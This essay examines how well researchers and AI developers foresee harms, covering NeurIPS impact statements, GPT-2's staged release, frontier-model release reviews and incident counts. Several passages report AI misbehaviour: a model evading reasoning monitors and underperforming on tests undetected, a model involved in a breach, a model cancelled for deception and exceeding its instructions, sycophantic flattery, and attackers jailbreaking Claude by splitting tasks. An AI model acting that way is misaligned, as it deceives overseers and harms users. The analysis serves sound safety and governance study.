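The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 are a large written record of researchers trying to foresee the effects of their own work. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and counted certain words in all of them. They also read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see whether its authors had effectively declined to write one.

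About 10 per cent of papers opted out of writing a statement, including 25 per cent of those on theory but only 2 per cent of those on applications. The average statement was 169 words. Authors used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, but this is a crude measure because they can describe benefits and dangers without such words. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on their statements.

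Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped the effects that authors described, counting benefits as well as harms.

| Subject | Statements mentioning it | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 58 | 19% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 19 | 6% |
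| Media, including misinformation and deepfakes | 18 | 6% |

Together, the researchers thought of many kinds of harm, but most predictions were vague. About 64 per cent of the statements said who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 31 of the 300 mentioned timing, usually only to distinguish immediate effects from later ones. Some authors added a single sentence of caution to a list of benefits. One team wrote that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses and that theirs was "no exception".

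Boyarskaya and colleagues noticed other gaps when they read 35 of the papers before the conference. Some authors counted only war or mass disaster as harm, and some assumed that only users, never developers, had bad intentions. An author with such a narrow view of harm may sincerely report none while overlooking a person who loses a job or a loan.

None of these studies compared the predictions with later incidents, and no other known study has, so it is unknown how accurately researchers predicted the harms they named. The statements would be hard to score, because no later event can disprove a warning that malicious people could misuse a method if the warning gives no date, victim or scale. Ashurst and colleagues have published their dataset, so somebody could at least test whether methods that came with a specific warning were misused more often than similar methods without one.

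### Why researchers miss foreseeable harms

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had already seen some from their own work. But none looked for them routinely, doing so instead when prompted by a grant application, ethics board or conference, or after something had gone wrong. One had released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it, but the public entered more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

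Some of the scientists thought harm was unlikely because their intentions were good. Others said their work was too preliminary to matter, but none could say at what stage it would start to matter. Several relied on their human-subjects board to catch such harms, although under federal rules, American boards are not supposed to consider them.

In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) report similar habits among 25 people with experience in company research labs. At least 16 said they began thinking about impact statements only when a paper was nearly due. All but two confused the effects of published research with research integrity or the protection of participants.

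Their interviews also suggest that some missed harms were foreseeable. A computational biologist could think of only one danger, that someone might make a biological weapon, and dismissed it, believing the government would notice. A virtual-reality researcher at a financial company trusted its lawyers and security engineers to deal with misuse. When the interviewers took them through an assessment form, both thought of ways people might accidentally misuse their work. Stanford's ethics panel likewise raised issues that most of its applicants for small grants had missed.

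Asking people to list risks may not be enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered wider effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

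In other cases somebody saw the danger but kept quiet or was ignored. Deng and colleagues heard from a junior researcher who had worried about misuse of a face-swapping program, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because their manager was excited about the project and they did not want to be "a buzz killer". Another said that a development team had added facial recognition to a tool for employees and ignored the research group's guidelines. An outside reviewer might have helped the junior researcher by asking directly about misuse, but the development team already had advice and had no incentive to follow it.

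People also sometimes foresee harms and drop an idea before it reaches review, so no review records the decision. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues that an adviser had turned down a research idea because of its possible harmful uses. Both interview studies are small and rely on self-reports, so they cannot show how often advisers do this or how often researchers stay silent.

### GPT-2: the right misuse, years early

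In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The company acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model.

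Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic specialists in language technology had reacted largely negatively. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delays gave the company time to study each version before releasing the next. Staff watched public forums, including some where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, particularly after the first wave of publicity, but few who seemed to have much technical knowledge. By November, staff had not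 seen anyone write code to use the model for spam or phishing.

OpenAI's outside partners tested how a more capable person could misuse GPT-2. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model on extremist writing and found that these versions could produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 wrote. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

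That finding covered only the people OpenAI could observe. Unlike amateurs, governments and skilled criminals generally do not discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups might be working on misuse unseen.

All four feared misuses have since occurred with later models. In 2023, iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites filled with AI-written articles in its first count. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified more than 3,000, and The Decoder reported that the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

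Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned. Some of their owners had posed as law firms or US officials, and others had run influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned another group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts that had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing.

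OpenAI had therefore predicted the kinds of misuse correctly but could not say when they would become common or which model people would use. Its later forecasts were more precise about the conditions that would lead to misuse. In November 2019 the company expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that an easy-to-use public service could let unskilled people misuse the technology, though they could not predict when one would appear. OpenAI launched such a service, ChatGPT, three years later. It had foreseen the risk, but it could watch for misuse of ChatGPT and ban people, which it could not do once they had downloaded GPT-2.

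At the end of 2019, an evaluator might have called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a false alarm, but today the same evaluator might say the warning was right about the harm and wrong about which model would cause it. Neither judgement establishes whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile. The delay gave researchers time to study detection, and OpenAI built a classifier that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time. But the delay probably prevented little misuse, since the first large counts of AI-written news sites came about four years after the announcement.

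Staged release is one answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because a developer can learn from a small release while it can still hold back the next one. This works only if misuse becomes visible between stages. GPT-2's releases were about three months apart, so problems that took years to develop could not affect the release decisions.

### Early warnings about fake images

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of people, were already a familiar problem by 2020, so researchers didn't need unusual foresight to warn about them. Many of the recorded warnings came from authors rather than reviewers. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one team who wrote that people could use its image-editing method to spread fake news. Another team said that making images easier to create could help people with less technical skill make harmful deepfakes. Some authors suggested detection tools or regulation.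 NeurIPS published these papers with the warnings in them.

The NeurIPS reviewer also saw the danger of an image generator in 2021, but was willing to accept it because others posed the same risk. Convincing fake pictures have since become much easier to make, and the warnings did little to restrict what people could later use.

Reviewers also could not have told from the warnings which papers would matter most. In the sample, 18 of 300 statements discussed effects on the media, which suggests a total of roughly 110 among the year's 1,898 papers. Not all of those papers made fakes easier to produce, and at least one team hoped to help detect false articles. But even a reviewer certain that deepfakes would spread would have found dozens of papers at a single conference that could plausibly contribute, with no obvious way to pick out the important ones.

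The most important contribution might not have been among them. A method that makes neural networks cheaper to train helps everyone who trains an image generator, including people who want to make fakes. Its authors may never mention images. Efficiency was the most common subject in the table, and authors usually described it as a benefit. A few recognized that it could also cause harm, including one team who noted that cheaper devices for running neural networks could worsen surveillance.

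### Whether one paper makes a difference

Benjamin Biggs and colleagues, who worked on reconstructing human bodies from images, argued in their 2020 impact statement that their method only improved on existing ones, so it was unlikely to help anybody misuse technology "already available to anyone". A language researcher similarly told Do and colleagues that someone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model".

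The argument is often correct about a single paper, because withholding one method changes little if a misuser can easily switch to another. OpenAI's threat reports support this to some extent. In 2025 the company found that misusers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, and increasingly appeared to be using more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Losing access to one model might have inconvenienced them without stopping them.

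Each team can truthfully say that its own paper made little difference, even when many such papers together have a large effect. Suppose 20 papers each reduce the cost of making a convincing fake video by 10 per cent. Together they cut the cost to about 12 per cent of its original level (0.9²⁰). If one of them had never appeared, the cost would still have fallen to about 14 per cent.

This reply is a better argument for a rule that covers all 20 papers, such as requiring everyone who builds a tool for imitating real people to control access to it. It does not show that a conference should reject one of the 20, which would punish one team and leave the cost almost unchanged. With a general rule, reviewers would have to foresee a kind of harm, which they can often do, without having to guess which paper will prove decisive. The rule would also restrict the useful applications of all 20 papers,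 and researchers could avoid it by publishing where it did not apply.

Something that an expert can build in a month is not available to a teenager until somebody packages it, which also weakens the argument that a technology is already available. A reviewer can therefore ask who would gain a new ability, and how soon another team would provide it anyway. With GPT-2, people who could use a finished model but not train one stood to gain the most. They did not have to wait for OpenAI, because students at Brown University published a similar model before the company released its own.

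## How AI models are reviewed before release, and with what record

In 2019 OpenAI described its cautious release of GPT-2 as an experiment. By late 2026 the largest AI developers had written procedures for pre-release review. This review consists of the tests and decisions that determine whether a company may deploy a model or publish its weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy). Governments have begun to set some requirements, but the companies still write most of the rules and do most of the testing.

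### From capability tests to a system card

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test new models for abilities that could lead to severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would make an existing route to severe harm easier, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training produce a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it would open a new route to severe harm.

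OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and had staff and outsiders try to break it. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with users the company had identified as high-risk, and set up automated monitoring that runs whenever the model uses tools.

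A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends which safeguards the model needs. When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards. Outsiders usually see this report only after the company has made its decision.

Developers sometimes disclose unfavourable findings in these reports. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, which matters because a capability test detects only the abilities a model displays. OpenAI noted that the finding came mostly from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested,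 so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Other results are harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe enough.

The framework also covers a narrow range of harms. In the 2025 version, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI falls below both thresholds. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a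 live plug, and a support chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave harmful weight-loss advice. Developers test for some harms of this kind, but not in the part of the process that has formal thresholds.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Delaware's attorney general not to object to its corporate restructuring. Under the terms OpenAI accepted, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in 2024, gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer".

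The people who make these decisions also need the company to make money. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers therefore design their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, and cut testing short when competitors are close behind. The 2025 framework explicitly allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that holding back its own model would do little good if people could get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If two companies both reason this way, each could wait for the other to lower its standards, or use the other's release as a reason to lower its own.

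The companies sometimes reach different conclusions about the same kind of risk. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on models over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own protections were good enough to carry on. Anthropic may have had better safeguards, a less worrying model, or leaders who tolerated more risk, but outsiders had no common test for telling which.

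### What governments ask for

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

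In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot count how many models officials have examined or how often they asked for changes, or judge whether they asked for the right ones. Thirty days is also too short to detect some harms. Williams and Scurrell give the example of a user who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot over several months.

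The European Union's binding AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which also requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market.

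A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but from August 2026 the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. California's transparency law covers the largest developers. OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions.

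All these rules target very large general-purpose models. The virologist's influenza model would be much smaller and do only one thing, so it would fall far below the European threshold. If she posted it online herself, no developer's safety group would review it either.

### Releases that review delayed or stopped

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is one of the clearest cases of tests changing a release. In early August 2026, after internal tests, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay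 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to give paying subscribers access within days. It restricted the most powerful hacking features to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Review had delayed the model and led to stronger safeguards, but most customers still got it within weeks of the first warning.

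By then OpenAI also had reason to worry about what models could do before release. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, unnamed model, had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated the unnamed model and was isolating its test environments more strictly to stop models from getting out and breaking into other companies' systems. A decision about public release could not have prevented harm from a model still inside the company.

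After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. It now also requires models to pass behavioural tests before staff may use them internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. This would move part of the review to a stage when the developer can still change the training.

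Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

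This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can lead it to cancel a launch. Williams and Scurrell's point about incentives still partly applies, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost less by cancelling an update than it would have by cancelling its only competitive model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The public learned of the cancellation because the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Developers may have quietly dropped or delayed other models, so a count of known cancellations would probably be too low. The faults Jain described concerned the model's own conduct and could have hurt a user who trusted it too much, but the case provides little evidence of how well OpenAI recognises what a malicious user could do.

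### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic has dealt with malicious users partly by selling the same model in two forms. In spring 2026 it considered its first Mythos-class model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were good enough, and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with safeguards against hacking and requests for sensitive biological information (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

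Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for security or biomedical research must apply through one of two verification programmes.

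Review therefore changed who could use which abilities, rather than just adding a warning. A hospital's security team can ask for help that Anthropic would refuse a stranger. This system depends on Anthropic checking applicants properly and on Fable's safeguards working, since a user who got around them would be using the same model that Anthropic restricts to approved organisations.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards and said that this substantially reduced false positives (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Refusing a biology student's ordinary homework question is a drawback of the system, much like a committee holding up a harmless project. To tell whether the change made the safeguards more accurate or just more lenient, readers would need to know how many dangerous requests they caught before and after it.

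### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The company published an unusually detailed account of the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People often like answers that agree with them, and this signal weakened another one that had limited flattery.

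Before release, the update did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions, even though the measured results were good. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". None of its release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

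People inside OpenAI had foreseen this type of harm, and some testers noticed that something was wrong with this model. The review failed at the last step, when OpenAI gave more weight to figures showing that users were happy than to a vague warning from a few people. Those figures were misleading because users' approval was part of the problem. For example, a person who gets flattering advice to quit their job may well give it a thumbs-up.

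OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it had since learned that there was no such thing as a small launch. A company that examines new models thoroughly but approves updates with little scrutiny can miss a harmful change to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use.

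OpenAI was able to undo its mistake quickly. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version over the next day or so. This did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI has given no estimate of how many people did.

### The models that Washington withdrew

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both it and Mythos 5, the restricted version. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

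Government officials may have recognised a danger that Anthropic had missed or accepted, or they may have stopped models that were safe enough, in which case users lost 19 days for nothing. To tell which, an outside evaluator would need to compare the officials' evidence with the company's own tests and know what had changed by July. The models' return does not settle the question, because a model can return either after a real improvement or after a reviewer drops a mistaken objection.

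The order showed that a government can stop a model after its developer has approved it. Williams and Scurrell object that trade policy and the companies' own disclosures governed the whole episode, and that no independent evaluator could challenge the decisions. Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose, since Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign buyers. They worked here only because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls.

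### Misuse that developers found later

Developers also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI has reported scams and influence campaigns that used models that had already passed its review. Anthropic has described more serious cases. In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, it wrote that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

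The next month Anthropic noticed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a few. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company.

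Anthropic foresaw that people would try to use its models for hacking, and it tested for this before release. The attackers succeeded by disguising their purpose, so these cases are mainly failures of the safeguards rather than of foresight. A model will refuse a tester who asks it to attack a hospital, so the tester would have to split the attack into many harmless-looking requests to find this weakness.

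The reports can't show how often review fails. A developer finds only the misuse that its monitoring can detect, and it chooses which cases to publish. A developer with good monitoring may therefore look worse than one that hardly checks. The reports will also largely exclude misuse of downloadable models, which developers cannot monitor. Some of the reported cases may not mean that the decision to release was a mistake, because reviewers can expect some misuse and still reasonably conclude that a model will do more good than harm.

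Many organisations that use AI do even less to find harm. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9 per cent of small firms did. In medicine, another study found that 9 per cent of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan to monitor for problems after release.

### What incident counts measure

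The most widely quoted figures on harm from AI come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report.

| Year | AI incidents recorded | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | +56% |
| 2025 | 362 | +55% |

This rise may not mean that pre-release review is getting worse. The Index takes its counts from a public database built largely from news reports, so they depend on what journalists notice and what volunteers submit. Williams and Scurrell think the true number is far higher, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only very serious cases.

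The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. If the number of users doubled in a year when incidents rose by 55 per cent, incidents per user would have fallen by about 22 per cent. A dangerous model may cause no incidents if few people use it, while a popular one can cause dozens.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give a miss rate, because it would leave out the harmful models that reviewers stopped. The database also includes driverless cars, face recognition that led to wrongful arrests, and fake videos made with tools that perhaps nobody reviewed.

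### Microsoft's count of sensitive cases

Case counts from reviewers would fill part of this gap, and Microsoft has published some. Since 2019 its staff have had to refer a planned use of AI to a central team if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team reviews much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework covers. It reviews products and customers' projects as well as models, so it can consider who will use a system and for what.

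According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the team had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023. About 300 arrived in 2023, compared with an average of roughly 170 a year before that, and nearly 70 per cent of that year's cases involved generative AI. The increase came as Microsoft was adding generative AI to many of its products. It could mean that staff were proposing riskier uses, had become more careful about referring them, or were simply working on more AI projects.

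The totals show that staff refer a steady flow of cases and that the programme handles them, but they do not separate projects the team approved unchanged from those it altered or refused. They also leave out any sensitive project that an employee failed to refer.

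## Which lessons carry over to AI releases

The history of research boards suggests a pessimistic argument about the review of AI models before release:

1. Research boards seldom flag downstream harm.
2. They miss it for identifiable reasons. Their remit excludes it, risky projects never reach them, members do not recognise the danger, or they lack the power or motive to act.
3. Pre-release review of AI models shares those reasons.
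4. Therefore pre-release review will miss most downstream harm too.

### Whether boards really miss so much

Some boards seldom flag downstream harm, but others often do. Nature's publisher flagged hardly any biology manuscripts as security risks, while Stanford's ethics panel found a risk of deliberate misuse in most of one institute's projects. The two reviewed different research, but their instructions also differed, as Stanford asked every applicant about harm to society.

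A low count may also mean that dangerous projects are rare, or that researchers drop them before review. Review can plausibly deter researchers only where they expect a refusal. The US health department declined to fund the most dangerous part of two pathogen proposals. Some virologists may have stopped proposing such work as a result, which would help explain why the P3CO framework led to so few referrals. Journals and AI conferences almost never reject a paper over downstream harm, so authors have much less reason to fear a refusal from them.

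The rarity of harm is harder to rule out as an explanation, especially for catastrophic misuse. But rarity cannot explain why two sets of NeurIPS committees, reading the same papers, mostly flagged different ones. Their flags covered every kind of ethical concern, however, not just downstream harm. The evidence therefore supports the weaker premise that most boards have never shown they can catch downstream harm. This implies only that AI developers should have to show that their reviews work.

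The boards also failed for different reasons. The law excluded downstream harm from what human-subjects boards review, the P3CO framework relied on a vague test for which research to refer, and the work reached journals too late. Whether review of AI releases will fail depends on which of these weaknesses it shares.

### What the reviewers may consider

AI developers have a big advantage over human-subjects boards in what they are meant to check for, because one of the main purposes of the developers' tests is to prevent misuse by strangers.

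The advantage is greatest for deliberate, catastrophic misuse. Slower and smaller harms, such as GPT-4o's flattery, get less attention. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers also wrongly design their tests around a typical healthy adult. Some older people find it harder to judge what a chatbot is and how far to trust it, but still make decisions about their savings and medical care. Few safety tests cover that combination. Williams and Scurrell present their account of how risk changes with age as hypotheses, which other researchers have yet to validate.

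*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes widening the remit of outside auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This would bring in harms like flattery, but it could also produce so many flags that reviewers struggle to pick out the serious ones, as may have happened at Stanford.

### Updates, internal use and altered copies

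Another advantage of AI review is that a developer is unlikely to accidentally skip its safety review for a flagship model, because a launch involves many people and attracts public attention. A virologist, by contrast, could decide on her own that her project needed no dual-use review.

Developers are less reliable about referring anything smaller than a launch to reviewers. The GPT-4o update looked too minor to announce, and an OpenAI model was involved in the breach of Hugging Face before anyone had to decide whether to release it. Outsiders can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new data, and the developer's reviewers may never see the result.

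*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can undo a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, so it did badly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the paper's authors then fine-tuned it on human virus sequences. The altered model was better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. A reviewer who tested only the original could have correctly concluded that it did badly on human viruses, but the test would not have shown what the model could do after fine-tuning.

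Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling biological data. They sort it into five tiers and would leave the lowest, which holds the vast majority, unrestricted. The highest tier includes measurements of how variants of potential pandemic viruses evade immunity. The virologist's antibody data would probably belong there, so this scheme could cover a project that rules for very large models miss. The proposal depends on a model needing such data to become dangerous. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will spread or survive from genetic sequences alone, and that the tiers would need revision if this kind of prediction works widely.

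### Testing a model and reading a paper

A journal reviewer has to guess whether a virologist's findings would help an amateur. If she builds an AI model, its reviewers can test this by having the model rank influenza variants, comparing its answers with laboratory results, and watching what an amateur manages to do with it. They can repeat the tests after each change to the model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test models with the safeguards removed, to find out how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail. They report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This shows that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, but not what share of the problems they find.

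Direct testing has an advantage over reading papers, but testers still have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Williams and Scurrell point out that most people on developers' own testing teams are adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for ordinary conversation. Inviting child psychologists and specialists in ageing would help, just as a microbiologist would help an AI conference assess the influenza model.

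In one respect papers are easier to review, because a manuscript, unlike some AI models, cannot behave differently when someone is examining it.

### Who gains from a release

An AI developer has more control over a release than a journal has over a finding. No other company could launch GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI cancelled it, whereas researchers can send a rejected paper to another journal. The people in charge of an AI release can therefore usually prevent a harm if they want to.

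AI developers decide whether to release their own models, and they profit from releasing them. A paper's author also gains from publication, but does not sit on the committee that decides whether to publish it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

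Public research has had a milder version of the same conflict. The institute that funded most American research on enhanced pathogens also decided which proposals to send for departmental review. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a neutral body, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders, should enforce the rules. The lesson applies even more strongly to AI companies, because an approval can directly bring them revenue.

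Companies also have some commercial reasons not to release a harmful product, since harm can drive away customers, damage public trust and lead to lawsuits. These risks are most likely to influence a company when the harm is sudden and easy to trace. A developer may suffer little if its chatbot gradually makes thousands of people more dependent on it.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on military and surveillance uses of AI, proposes giving committees that include people from affected communities a veto over the transfer and deployment of models, but not over research or publication. Specific dangers would trigger the veto, and developers could appeal.

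Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a simple model in which responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more organisations share it. With six organisations and a 95 per cent chance of coordination at each of five steps, only about 13 per cent of the responsibility is enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). The model assumes that a veto raises this figure to 100 per cent, so the calculation illustrates the argument but does not test it. They also cite human-subjects boards as a precedent, but those boards' veto does not extend to most downstream harm.

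A milder option is an advisory body like the NSABB, the American panel that considered the bird-flu papers. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, suggested exploring one for AI. It acknowledged that the NSABB had reversed its advice on the flu research, so nobody learned whether the journals would have followed the original recommendation. An advisory body would bring in outside judgement, but the developer could still ignore its advice.

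### Taking a model back

A company can correct some of its reviewers' mistakes by changing or withdrawing a hosted model, but a journal cannot take back what people have read. This is perhaps the strongest reason to expect AI review to do better than research boards.

A company loses the ability to withdraw a model once it publishes the weights or someone steals them, so that ability also depends on the company's security.

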